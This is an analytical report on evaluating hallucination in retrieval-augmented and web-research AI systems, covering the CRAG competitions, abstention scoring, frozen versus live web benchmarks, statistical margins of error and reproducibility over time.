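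The teams responded sensibly to the scoring rule, because a small model is often more likely to be wrong than right about a blurred photograph. If the organisers wanted an assistant that answers more often, they could have set a minimum answer rate or a smaller penalty at the start. Meta's *Submission Selection Deadline* (2025) later gave a rate above 80% as an example of high abstention for tasks 2 and 3. Meta disqualified none of the top teams for abstaining.

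Human grading then changed the order. In task 2, Team_NVIDIA rose from fourth on the automatic leaderboard to first. BlackPearl's paper, *Solution for Meta KDD Cup' 25* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), attributes such changes to the strictness of the automatic judge. Human graders accepted some answers that the judge had marked wrong, which most helped teams with many answers marked wrong.

That can't be the whole explanation for Team_NVIDIA. On the leaderboard it had 15.1% right and 7.5% wrong, so its score could have reached only 22.6 if human graders had accepted every answer, but its final score was 23.3. The graders may have seen a different version of the system, since each team could nominate two submissions for the final, or the organisers may have averaged the questions differently.

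### Better pages for the model

In 2024, teams had to clean the stored HTML pages before choosing passages. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues note that the winner, db3, also reranked its search results. *Revisiting the Solution of Meta KDD Cup 2024* describes team APEX's system, which chose web passages with an embedding model. It also picked out the names in each question, used them to call the right mock API, and combined the API's response with the web text.

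The knowledge graph made a large difference. db3's score rose by 14.3 points from task 1 to task 2, which added the mock APIs, and by another 5.1 in task 3, which added 45 web pages. In Yang and colleagues' simple baseline, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose by only 8.5 points with the APIs. The two gains aren't strictly comparable, because teams could build a different system for each task.

In 2025, the main difficulty was working out what the photograph showed. db3's paper, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25*, gives the example of "When does this car stop production?", asked about a photograph of a Volkswagen Beetle. Their system handled such questions as follows:

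1. A Llama model sorted the question into one of eight subjects, with 91% accuracy, and sent mathematics problems to a set of calculation tools.
2. For most other subjects, a Llama model rewrote the question to include the car's name.
3. The web search returned chunks of text for the new question. The team used the text that the organisers had already extracted, so it didn't need to clean any HTML.
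4. A second model reranked the chunks.
5. Several trained versions of Llama answered, and the system combined their answers.

Xia and colleagues estimated how many questions the system could potentially answer with different rewriting methods:

| Search query | Potentially answerable |
|---|---|
| Original question | About 33% |
| Rewritten by Llama | About 40% |
| Rewritten by Llama after training on GPT-4o's examples | About 44% |
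| Rewritten by GPT-4o | About 46% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o after seeing the correct answer | About 60% |

The last row deliberately uses the correct answer, which usually contains the object's name, to show roughly what the search could achieve if the system always recognised the object. The 14-point gap between the two GPT-4o rows is larger than any gain the team got from training Llama to write better queries. When asked only for the object's name, GPT-4o was right about 40% of the time and Llama about 20%.

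### Training a model to abstain

db3 also trained its model to recognise questions it would probably get wrong. Xia and colleagues ran their own system on the training questions and compared its answers with the references. If an answer was wrong, they changed the target reply for that question to "I don't know". They then trained the model on pairs of replies, preferring a correct answer to an abstention and an abstention to a false answer. They also used reinforcement learning with a reward modelled on the competition's score. The correct reply in this training depends on what the system can find, so a team that improves its search has to make the labels again.

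BlackPearl used similar labels and published the effect of each step on its automatic score in task 3:

| Step added | Score |
|---|---|
| Training on questions with search results | 7.0 |
| Examples that teach abstention | 13.2 |
| Several search queries per question | 14.7 |
| Reranking | 15.1 |
| Fewer abstention examples | 17.6 |

Teaching abstention and then adjusting how much of it to teach added 8.7 points, while the two improvements to search added only about two. Better search might have helped more if the team had added it first.

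CRUISE, third in task 1, did no such training and checked each answer after the model had written it. Chen, Wongso and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Stage Verification-Centric Framework for Mitigating Hallucination in Multi-Modal RAG*, describe the procedure:

1. A small model decides whether the question needs outside information and whether it concerns current events.
2. If it needs outside information, the system searches, reranks the paragraphs and keeps at most three.
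3. The main model answers twice, once with those paragraphs and once without them.
4. The same model checks whether the two answers agree.
5. It then checks the answer against the photograph and the paragraphs, breaks the question into parts, and gives a confidence score from 0 to 1.
6. The system gives the answer only if the two versions agree and the confidence is at least 0.9, or exactly 1.0 if the search found nothing useful. Otherwise it replies "I don't know".

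Search is most valuable when the model doesn't know the answer, but then its answers with and without search will usually differ. A system that requires them to agree will then discard the search-based answer, even though it may be correct.

In the team's own test, simple retrieval answered 27.9% of questions correctly and 62.5% wrongly, while the full system answered 14.4% correctly and 2.9% wrongly. The published percentages all fit a test of 104 questions. If so, correct answers fell from 29 to 15 and wrong ones from 65 to three. The checks worked much better than abstaining at random, since 18 answers picked at random from the simple system would have included only five or six correct ones. But a test this small has a margin of error of nearly eight points, and the full system scored 11.5 on it, well above the 6.7 that CRUISE received in the final.

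### More knowledge or more caution?

Wang and colleagues compare a winning system with its base model and with three commercial models that used their own web search. For single questions, the results were:

| System | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B with simple retrieval | 35.3% | 20.8% | 43.9% | −8.6 |
| Winning team | 29.3% | 61.2% | 9.6% | 19.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.7% | 5.8% | 48.5% | −2.8 |
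| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.2% | 3.1% | 38.7% | 19.5 |
| GPT-5 | 62.7% | 6.8% | 30.5% | 32.2 |

They don't name the winning team, and its score matches none of the final scores that Meta announced.

A system that abstained on every question would have scored 0, higher than both the base model and Claude. The winning team scored 28.3 points higher than its base model because its wrong answers fell by 34.3 percentage points, while its correct answers fell by six.

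The winner was more cautious than the base model and good at choosing when to be cautious. It answered about 39% of the questions, and three quarters of those answers were right. If the base model had kept the same number of its answers, chosen at random, fewer than half would have been right and it would have scored about −4. Most of the winner's improvement therefore came from giving right answers and withholding wrong ones.

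Going by these figures, the winner's whole result could come from better selection of which questions to answer. A base model that declined every question it would have got wrong could have given 35.3% right answers and no wrong ones. db3's experiments with rewritten questions suggest that better search also gave models more useful information. To separate the two effects, the organisers could make the winning system answer every question and compare its accuracy with the base model's under the same rule.

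A larger model can also score higher mainly by abstaining. With the same simple retrieval, Llama 3.2 90B scored 10.3, about 19 points more than the 11B version. It answered only 30.1% of the questions correctly, but it got just 19.8% wrong.

GPT-5 clearly outscores the winning team under CRAG's scoring, which deducts one point for each wrong answer. It gave more than twice as many correct answers as the winning team, but also more than three times as many wrong ones. If the penalty were more than about 1.6 points, the winning team would score higher.

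### What was unequal

The comparison between the winner and GPT-5 was unequal. Wang and colleagues report the winner's results on the private questions and everyone else's on the public ones. The private set included two subjects that competitors could not practise on, which probably made it harder. The winner was also limited to a small model, one chip and ten seconds, while GPT-5 had none of these limits and could search the whole web. Wang and colleagues acknowledge most of these differences and say that the general trend still holds. That seems reasonable for the number of correct answers, but it is impossible to tell from the figures how much of GPT-5's advantage came from the model and how much from its search.

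Conditions were not fully equal even among competitors, because teams with more computing power could train more versions of a model and keep the best. BlackPearl used eight A100 chips for training. LiveRAG, a competition held between March and May 2025, was stricter. Every team had to use the same document collection and the same model, Falcon3-10B-Instruct (Carmel, Filice and colleagues, 2025, *SIGIR 2025 – LiveRAG Challenge Report*). That makes differences in retrieval and prompting easier to see, but a team can't show that another model would make better use of the pages.

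### Commercial products in 2024

Yang and colleagues had put CRAG's public test questions to five commercial products in 2024. People graded the answers, and the products used their own search. The scores are now history, but the effect of weighting the questions is still instructive:

| Product | Wrong, equal weights | Score, equal weights | Score, weighted by traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Pro | 17.9% | 50.6 | 60.5 |
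| Gemini Advanced | 16.6% | 49.3 | 59.3 |
| ChatGPT Plus | 25.0% | 41.5 | 41.8 |
| Meta SG | 16.0% | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| Perplexity | 25.3% | 34.9 | 45.9 |

For the last column, Yang and colleagues gave more weight to the question types most common in a real question-answering service, and equal weight to each of the five subjects. Four products gained about ten points, but ChatGPT Plus gained almost nothing and fell from third place to last. Its weakness must have been in common question types. The organisers kept the weights secret, so nobody else can check how much the ranking depends on them.

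The 2024 competition also weighted its final scores by traffic. With this weighting, db3 scored 47.8, higher than ChatGPT Plus and Perplexity, although db3 was limited to Llama models on four fairly old chips and had a time limit that the products did not. Copilot Pro took 11.6 seconds per answer, which would have been too slow for the competition. But unlike the products, db3 could query the knowledge graph that had supplied 45% of CRAG's questions and their answers.

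### When a gap between teams means something

Another set of questions of the same kind would give slightly different scores. With automatic grading, each question contributes 1, 0 or −1. If *a* is the share of right answers, *w* the share of wrong ones and *n* the number of questions, the standard error of the score is

√( [(*a* + *w*) − (*a* − *w*)²] / *n* )

and the 95% margin of error is about twice that. Abstentions always contribute 0, so a system that abstains often has a more stable score.

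CRAG-MM's public test has roughly 1,400 to 1,900 single questions, depending on which two subjects Wang and colleagues held back. GPT-5's score therefore has a margin of error of four to five points. The winning team's score has a margin of about two points because it was measured on the larger private set. Chance can't plausibly explain the 12.5-point gap between them. In 2024, Copilot Pro and Gemini Advanced each had a margin of error of about four points, so Copilot's 1.3-point lead with equal weights could be due to chance.

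Two teams that answer the same questions can be compared more precisely, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. The calculation uses the difference between their scores on each question. In task 2 of 2025, Team_NVIDIA beat db3 by 1.2 points. Suppose people graded 2,700 questions and the two teams' scores differed by one point on 30% of them. The margin of error for the difference would be about 2.1 points, so the lead could be luck. If they differed on only 5%, the margin would be about 0.8 points and the lead would probably be real. Outsiders can't do this calculation because Meta's announcement doesn't include the teams' answers or the number that people graded.

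For conversations, the margin of error should be calculated with each conversation as one unit, because a system that mistakes a Beetle for another car in the first turn may get every later turn wrong too. CRAG-MM's conversations average 4.9 turns, so counting each turn as an independent question could understate the margin by a factor of up to 2.2.

The formula also assumes that nobody has used the test questions to choose the system. In the last three weeks of the 2025 competition, the leaderboard showed scores on the private set, and each team could submit up to ten systems per week for each task, or about 30 in total. The best score from that many attempts is likely to be partly luck. Xia and colleagues had the same problem with their own validation questions. They searched for the best combination of trained models for each subject and found large improvements, but most of these disappeared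 on the leaderboard, so they submitted a simpler combination that overfitted less. The organisers could have avoided the problem in the final ranking by keeping some questions off the leaderboard until every team had chosen its system.

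## Testing the frozen copy against the live web

A system that wins a competition on stored pages may do worse on the live web, where people will use it. To find out, researchers can run the same system on the same questions, once with stored pages and once with live search. Few have done so. How closely the results have to match depends on the purpose of the test.

### Scores, rankings and errors

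A company that wants to publish a hallucination rate from a frozen test needs the frozen and live tests to give equal scores, because readers will take the figure as an estimate of how often the product hallucinates when they use it. A team choosing between two models only needs both tests to rank them the same way. If the stored pages lower every model's score by five points, the better model still comes first. A team repairing its own system needs both tests to produce the same kinds of error, or it may fix mistakes that users never see.

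A system can be equally accurate on the live web and on stored pages but give more wrong answers on one than on the other. Suppose it answers 60% of questions correctly on both. On the live web it gets 30% wrong and abstains on 10%, and on stored pages it gets 10% wrong and abstains on 30%. Its truthfulness score on CRAG's scale is then 30 on the live web and 50 on stored pages.

*LongEval at CLEF 2025* (2025), the report of a shared test for search systems, compared the systems' scores on copies of the web saved in different months. The scores had a correlation of 0.954 between March and May 2023, and 0.965 between March and August, where 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. For a collection of scientific documents, the correlation between two copies was only 0.708. Rankings of web search systems can therefore stay similar over several months of change. But these systems only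 ranked documents, and the test compared stored copies with each other rather than with the live web.

### Eleven agents on live and stored pages

Bosse and colleagues ran eleven agents on the 89 tasks in Deep Research Bench, twice per task on the live web and twice on stored pages. The average scores, out of 1, were:

| Agent's model | Live web | Stored pages | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.51 | 0.46 | −0.05 |
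| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, non-thinking | 0.48 | 0.39 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.46 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.42 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, non-thinking | 0.41 | 0.34 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Mistral Small | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.27 | 0.23 | −0.04 |
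| Gemma 3 | 0.20 | 0.24 | +0.04 |

Nine of the eleven scored lower on the stored pages, and the overall average fell by about 0.03. Bosse and colleagues suggest that their database may lack some relevant pages. They also point out that an agent may write different queries on each run even with the same information available.

The ranking changed less. Of the 55 pairs of agents in the table, 49 kept their order, five reversed it, and one, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, tied on the stored pages. But many of the pairs are as unequal as o3 and Gemma 3, which almost any test would rank correctly. Among the four best agents on the live web, only three of the six pairs kept their order. Someone using the stored pages to choose a leading model could have picked Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came fourth on the live web.

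With 89 tasks, differences this small may be due to chance. If each task were scored only as right or wrong, and an agent's result changed between live and stored pages on 20% of them, the margin of error for its score change would be about 0.09. That is as large as the biggest change in the table. Partial credit and second runs reduce the margin somewhat, but Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that the small sample makes rigorous analysis difficult.

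The pattern across agents is slightly stronger evidence. If freezing the pages made no difference, the scores of at least nine of the eleven agents would move in the same direction only about 7% of the time. This calculation treats the agents as independent, but they all faced the same tasks and the same gaps in the database. Comparing each agent's two live runs would show how much scores vary without freezing.

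The comparison was also a fairly easy test. RetroSearch keeps Google's live order, so the agents faced missing pages but not an unfamiliar ranking. A collection with its own retriever changes both the available pages and their ranking.

These scores can't show whether the agents made the same kinds of error, because on most of the tasks that ask for a number, an invented figure and an admission of failure both score 0. Bosse and colleagues also measured how often agents invented information in their tool calls, but they did not publish separate rates for live and stored pages.

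According to FutureSearch's *Deep Research Bench Leaderboard Goes Live*, the regular test for new models now uses the stored pages and has 91 tasks. FutureSearch tested commercial products on the live web because it could not connect them to the stored pages, so a product's live score is not directly comparable with an agent's score on stored pages. In the table above, live search alone raised scores by about 0.03 on average.

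### Reports written from two kinds of search

Ning and colleagues ran five systems on 1,000 queries, once with each system's usual commercial search and once with DeepResearchGym's search over ClueWeb22. A language model graded the resulting reports partly on how many key points they covered. The key points came from pages that people had clicked on when searching for the same subject.

| System | Key points, commercial search | Key points, frozen pages | Citation precision, commercial search | Citation precision, frozen pages |
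|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher | 60.61% | 64.67% | 89.11% | 85.36% |
| OpenDeepSearch | 32.92% | 42.81% | 85.86% | 81.32% |
| HuggingFace DeepSearch | 33.00% | 35.22% | 0.35% | 0.10% |
| Search-o1 | 28.92% | 29.93% | 0% | 0% |
| Search-R1 | 5.52% | 4.95% | 0% | 0% |

The ranking by key points stayed nearly the same. OpenDeepSearch and HuggingFace's system were level with each other when using commercial search, but OpenDeepSearch was almost eight points ahead on the frozen pages. The similar rankings are only modest evidence that the two kinds of search agree, because GPT-Researcher was far ahead with both. Ning and colleagues included Search-o1 and Search-R1 mainly as low reference points, because these systems write short answers instead of reports.

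Four of the five systems covered more key points with the frozen pages, but the grading probably favours those pages. The key points came from clicked pages in ClueWeb22, the collection that the frozen search uses. A commercial search engine might return equally good pages that contain different facts, and a report based on them would score lower.

Citation precision is closer to what a hallucination test measures, and it fell on the frozen copy for both systems that regularly cite sources. GPT-Researcher lost 3.75 points and OpenDeepSearch lost 4.54, which increased each system's shortfall from full support by about a third. Chance is unlikely to explain these drops over 1,000 queries. Even if precision varied between reports with a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error for the difference between two averages would be only about two points. A frozen test would therefore have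 made unsupported claims from these two systems look somewhat more common than they were with commercial search.

Ning and colleagues also compared each system's scores on the same query using the frozen copy and the live web. When a stronger system covered a query's key points well in one setting, it tended to cover them well in the other. Scores for citation support agreed least. Different pages can change both which claims a system makes and how well the pages support them.

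A developer who finds an unsupported claim in a frozen run therefore can't assume that the same question will produce one on the live web. Some of the disagreement may come from random variation in the models' writing or the judge's grading. Running each system twice with the same search would show how much.

### GPT-5 with Google

On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 scored 55.90% with BM25 and 70.12% with the embedding retriever. Chen and colleagues also give a score of 59.9% with Google's search API, but only in a figure caption, without specifying whether they used the 830 questions in BrowseComp-Plus or all 1,266 in the original BrowseComp. Either set could produce this score, since 497 of 830 and 758 of 1,266 both round to 59.9%.

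GPT-5 scored four points higher with Google than with BM25, and ten points lower with Google than with the embedding retriever. If it answered the same 830 questions each time, the first difference could be luck, but the second could not. The margin of error for a difference between two such scores is about five points, or less if the same questions are easy or hard in both tests.

If GPT-5 answered all 1,266 questions, the conclusion could be quite different, because the 436 questions that Chen and colleagues dropped may be harder than the rest. If GPT-5 got 40% of those right with Google, its accuracy on the other 830 would be about 70%, the same as with the embedding retriever.

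Changing the retriever on the frozen pages moved GPT-5's score by 14 points, more than the gap between its live Google score and either frozen score. Better ranking can raise frozen scores further. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 35.42% to 47.11% when Chen and colleagues added a model that reranked the top 20 results. A builder could choose a retriever that reproduces one agent's live score, but it might not reproduce another's, because a better retriever helps some agents much more than others.

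Researchers often report frozen and live results side by side without making them comparable. For example, *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) tests a method that hides old search results from an agent. It uses BrowseComp-Plus for the frozen test and three other question sets for the live one. If the method helps more in one setting, the difference in questions could be the cause.

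### Training on stored pages, then searching the live web

Transfer tests give less direct evidence. If an agent learns to search on stored pages and then does well on the live web, the stored pages must have posed some of the same problems.

Coelho, Magalhães and colleagues (2026) report such a test in *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training*. They trained two small Qwen3 models on ClueWeb22 through DeepResearchGym, then switched them to live results from Serper. The models first imitated successful searches by GPT-4.1 mini, then practised on their own and earned a reward for each correct answer. Average accuracy on seven question sets, always with live search, was:

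| Model | Before training | After imitation | After practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 43.9% | 55.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 59.8% | 64.1% | 71.3% |

The skills carried over to the live web. The larger model also scored 24.8% on GAIA, a set of harder questions for AI assistants, compared with 22.3% for ASearcher, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the live web. On WebWalker, which tests finding information by navigating websites, it scored 36.3%. ASearcher scored 21.5%, and BehaviorPrime, an agent with only 1.7 billion parameters, scored 37.2%. Coelho and colleagues treat WebWalker as the main exception to their competitive results and note that it covers several languages, while their training pages were all in English.

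These results don't show how far a frozen score would have been from a live one, because they all come from live search. The evidence also isn't independent of DeepResearchGym, since some of the researchers who produced it also built DeepResearchGym.

SearchGym is a more surprising case because its pages describe people and places that don't exist. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on these pages, then tested it with live search on GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch, another set of research questions. They compared it with two versions of ASearcher built on the same base model. They counted a question as correct if any of an agent's four attempts was right.

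| Training | GAIA | xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|
| SearchGym's invented pages | 42.72% | 49% |
| ASearcher, live web | 38.83% | 32% |
| ASearcher, local pages | 26.21% | 43% |

On the 103 GAIA questions, the SearchGym agent answered 44 correctly and the web-trained agent 40, a difference that could easily be chance. SearchGym's 17-point lead on xbench-DeepSearch is less likely to be chance. However, Zhang and colleagues report scores from the best version saved during training, which tends to inflate results.

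The two versions of ASearcher are a more useful comparison because they come from the same project. The version trained on the live web scored about 13 points higher than the other on GAIA but 11 points lower on xbench-DeepSearch.

*Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) concludes that agents trained on static or simulated pages "consistently underperform" those trained on the live web. The agents it compares came from different teams, though, and differed in more than their search. One web-trained agent was trained for 34 steps and the paper's own for 320, while another learned from unusually carefully written questions. *SAGE* (2026) moved agents from stored Wikipedia pages to Google. It describes the transfer as promising and reports an improvement on BrowseComp for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

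Even if results transferred from the frozen copy to the live web, that wouldn't justify using one agent's score to predict another's performance. *ClueFlow* (2026), a method for training search agents, produces separate versions of each model for live search and for fixed collections. If a developer publishes a BrowseComp-Plus score for the version trained on fixed collections but releases the other, the score is weak evidence of how the released version performs.

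### What the stored pages leave out

Researchers have measured few of the effects of leaving pages out of the frozen copy, so most conclusions about whether those effects make a test easier or harder are inference.

A frozen collection can support only questions about the past, which probably makes the test easier because a model may remember the answers from training. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) gives some evidence of this by comparing models' scores on BrowseComp and on newer questions. Models that scored between 51% and 77% on BrowseComp scored between 28.0% and 43.2% on the new set. GLM 5.1 fell from 68.0% to 33.9%, while DeepSeek v3.2 fell from 51.4% to 37.6% and overtook it. The paper attributes the change in ranking to some models relying on memory more than others. The new questions may also be harder, but that alone doesn't explain why the two models swapped places.

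A test is harder if the frozen collection lacks corrections. If the collection has only the mistaken reports, as a copy saved before the *Gold Mountain* retraction would, the test is unfair.

**Interactive pages and PDFs.** Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their collection doesn't capture interactive pages, changing layouts, multimedia or PDFs that haven't been converted to text. Dropping the questions that need such material, as they did with those about map distances, probably makes the test easier than real research, while keeping the questions without the material makes it harder.

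Converting documents to text can also hide a search tool's weaknesses. When Bosse and colleagues tested Claude's web search in 2025, it apparently could not read PDFs. A frozen collection that supplied the text of every PDF would not have exposed this. Their own agents could read pages but not click or scroll, even on the live web, so their comparison can't measure the effect of those actions.

**Blocked and slow sites.** On the live web, a site may refuse automated visitors or fail to load. Stored pages always open, which probably makes a frozen test easier. They also remove one possible cause of hallucination, where an agent guesses the contents of a page it can't open. The difference may be larger for ordinary agents than for those in Deep Research Bench, because in the live runs Bosse and colleagues' software tried each page in a browser, then requested it directly, and finally used a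 paid scraping service. But if a site blocks the builder's scraper too, its pages never enter the collection, and questions that depend on them become harder.

When a frozen collection lacks a rare page, a question can become impossible if the page was needed to answer it, or too easy if the page was misleading. Bosse and colleagues consider missing misleading pages especially important, because a builder can predict the route to the right answer more easily than the many routes to wrong ones. Collections built backwards from known answers, such as BrowseComp-Plus, are therefore probably easier than the web. The one measurement is consistent with this. When Chen and colleagues added more than nine million pages, Qwen3-32B's accuracy with the embedding retriever fell by about three points.

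The effect could reverse for better agents. An agent might find a good route that the builder never considered, when the collection lacks the pages needed to follow it. Bosse and colleagues expect stronger agents to take more predictable routes, but they aren't certain.

**Location and personal ranking.** A live search engine can adjust its results to the user's country, language or earlier searches, while a frozen retriever usually gives everyone the same ranking. This probably makes the frozen test harder for questions about local opening hours or prices. Most questions in these benchmarks concern films, companies or publications, and for those the effect is probably small and could make the test either easier or harder.

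Fixed pages can't reproduce deceptive content that changes in response to search agents' defences, a limitation that Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*. This probably also makes frozen tests easier than live ones.

These effects can offset each other. The average drop of 0.03 in Deep Research Bench could combine a larger loss from missing pages with a gain from pages that always load. A frozen test can therefore come close to the live score by coincidence, and the gap may widen when the agents or the questions change.

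### Is a live test more realistic?

Some researchers conclude that web research should be tested on the live web. Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026) built *LiveResearchBench*, a set of 100 tasks from daily life, business and academia that require current information from live sites. Building it took more than 1,500 hours. They argue that tasks should reflect what users need, mean the same thing to every reader, and require information newer than a model's training data. A frozen collection can meet the first two conditions, but it stops meeting the third once developers train models on pages newer than the copy.

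*Do Data Agents Need Semantic Metadata?* (2026), a comparison of agents that look for datasets, makes a similar case. It takes its queries from an established test, NTCIR-16, but replaces the stored documents with live Google indexes. The paper calls fixed collections "artificially sanitized" and argues that agents should be able to handle a messy web and newly published data. Fixed queries make the experiment easier to repeat, although the search results can still change.

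Live tests also have drawbacks. *ScholarGym* (2026), a benchmark for the search stage of research, cites an admission in *LiveResearchBench* that checking answers is costly and unreliable without a fixed set of correct ones. It also cites another study's finding that failures in live tests often come from timeouts and blocks on automated visitors rather than from the model.

Whether such failures should count depends on the purpose of the test. If a page times out and the assistant invents its contents, this misleads the user, so a test of the product should count the failure. In a comparison of two models, the failure is noise if one model happened to search when more pages were timing out.

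Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*. Testers can claim that one model is better than another only if they give both the same software, search conditions and budget. If they are comparing complete products, each can use its own software on the live web, provided that the tasks, grading and limits are the same for all. To claim that a result is robust, testers have to test the same model or product under several conditions chosen in advance. Zhu and colleagues call controlled and live tests "complementary evidence" and point out that a controlled test doesn't have to use static pages. WebArena, for example, gives agents working websites that researchers host themselves.

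For a robustness claim, they recommend reporting the range of scores. If Chen and colleagues used the same 830 questions throughout, GPT-5's accuracy ranged from 55.9% to 70.1% across two frozen retrievers and Google. This range is more informative than any single score because it shows how much accuracy depends on the search.

When the purpose is to compare models, this answers the objection that frozen tests are unrealistic. But a company that wants to present its hallucination rate on a frozen test as the rate its users will experience has to measure how much live and frozen results differ. This means running the same version of its system on the same questions with both live and stored pages, and recording the right answers, wrong answers and abstentions for each.

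The sample has to be fairly large. If 20% of questions get a wrong answer in only one of the two settings, it takes about 900 questions to measure the difference in wrong-answer rates to within three percentage points. Deep Research Bench has a tenth as many. DeepResearchGym's comparison was large enough, but it measured support for claims in long reports rather than wrong answers and abstentions.

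## Keeping the test repeatable over the years

A frozen collection keeps the pages the same, but a score also depends on the program that searches them, the model that answers and the judge that grades. Any of these can change or disappear, so a team that repeats a test a year later may record a different rate of wrong answers even if it has not changed its own system.

### Three releases in six weeks

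CRAG-MM's questions, indexes and search interface all went through new versions during the 2025 competition, according to the release notes of the CRAG-MM 2025 Challenge:

| Date in 2025 | New versions | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Interface 0.4.0, indexes 0.4 | Repaired both indexes; web search now compared queries with chunks instead of whole pages |
| 25 May | Questions 0.1.2, indexes 0.5 | Removed poor questions and added others; replaced the embedding model for text |
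| 2 June | Web index 0.6 | Repaired the index for the validation questions; added 10–20% more chunks |

The validation index released in May was faulty. In the AIcrowd forum thread *Image and web search API updates and feedback*, the competitor yikuan_xia reported looking up ten things from the validation questions and finding only five. The missing items included Gatorade and the television series *Suits*. The team's baseline also did much worse than with the earlier index. A system tuned during that week could have learned to abstain on questions that the repaired index can answer.

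The organisers advised teams to load the newest index automatically, and teams that did so needed no code changes when version 0.6 replaced 0.5. The same program could therefore search different pages on 1 June and 3 June. Automatic updates suit a competition, where everyone wants the repairs, but a published result needs a fixed version. AIcrowd's *Dataset Release* includes an example of fixing the version for the questions, with 0.1.1 named in the line of code that downloads them.

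Even with every version number, outsiders can't repeat all the scores. The organisers never released the first version of the public test, which they had used for the first leaderboard. They also announced that the final evaluation would use a larger index than the ones teams could download.

The surrounding software caused trouble too. AIcrowd's *Updated Starter-Kit Release* warned that changes to the agent interface were "not backward compatible", so teams had to update their own code. Later, the recommended version of vLLM, a program that runs language models, required a version of PyTorch that could not load the image model CLIP because of a security restriction. AIcrowd told teams to install vLLM first, then a newer PyTorch over it. Saving the whole working installation along with the data would make such a test easier to rerun in five years.

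### The embedding model and approximate search

An embedding index works only with the model that produced it, because another model's vectors for new queries aren't comparable with the stored ones. If a supplier withdraws the model, someone has to embed every document again, and the new index will rank pages differently. This nearly happened with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small in 2026. *Deprecation notice* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, relays an email about model shutdowns with the correction that this model would stay. Ning and colleagues used a publicly available model, MiniCPM-Embedding-Light, for DeepResearchGym, so other researchers can keep a copy.

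Search settings also affect which results the agent sees. DeepResearchGym's approximate search found 90.0% of the true top ten results with a list of 100 candidates and 95.4% with a list of 500. For an agent that makes 20 searches and reads ten results each time, the longer list would return about 11 more of the 200 true top results, and any of those pages could change the agent's next query.

### Running the same agent twice

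Language models usually choose each word partly at random. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains how one different word can lead an agent to a different search query and then different results. Setting the temperature to 0, which makes the model pick the most likely word, removes only some of this variation, because rounding and the way a server groups requests can still affect the output. Zhu and colleagues point out that the same open model can also write different text when run with vLLM than with two similar programs, SGLang and Transformers.

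Scores vary enough between runs to matter in comparisons. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same tasks, and one agent's scores ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%. *ModalSearcher* (2026) reports five runs of an agent that searches with text and images, with an average score of 48.1% and a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. When the same judge graded one fixed set of answers five times, the standard deviation was only 0.2 points, so most of the variation came from the agent.

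Some of the variation between runs also comes from search. *TaxoBench* (2026), which tests how well models organise research papers, ran every model three times. When the models received fixed input, the standard deviation on one of its main measures was at most 0.43 points. It was higher when they searched for themselves, although the strongest and weakest models stayed the same. *AgentSWE* (2026) found a standard deviation of 10.4 for one agent on BrowseComp, but from only four measurements.

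The sources cited vary even more than the scores. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) gave a commercial agent the same prompt ten times and compared the reports in pairs. The median overlap between their citations was just over 0.01, equivalent to two 50-source reports sharing one source. The results of checking one report for unsupported claims are therefore weak evidence about the next report on the same question.

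Suppose an agent has an even chance of correctly answering each question in a fixed 20% of BrowseComp-Plus's 830 questions, and always gets the same result on the rest. Its score would have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points across runs. The margin of error for the difference between two single runs would be about 2.2 points, so an apparent two-point gain from a new prompt could be due to chance.

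Repeating the runs makes small gains easier to detect, but the number of runs needed rises quickly as the gain shrinks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation from the coding experiment that detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs and a one-point gain about 36. More runs also can't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions.

### Models and judges that disappear

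One of CRAG's two judges was gpt-3.5-turbo-0125. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for both that model and gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09, the version of GPT-4 Turbo that Yang and colleagues tested. Unless OpenAI has given a particular customer continued access, nobody can now rerun that version of GPT-4 Turbo or grade new answers with the original pair of judges. The other judge, Llama 3, is still available because its weights are public.

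OpenAI will also shut down GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and o3 on 11 December 2026, then GPT-4.1 and the remaining versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. These include three of the ten models in the BrowseComp-Plus comparison and CRAG-MM's judge. OpenAI gave three months' notice of the January shutdowns, although it promises at least six months for generally available models.

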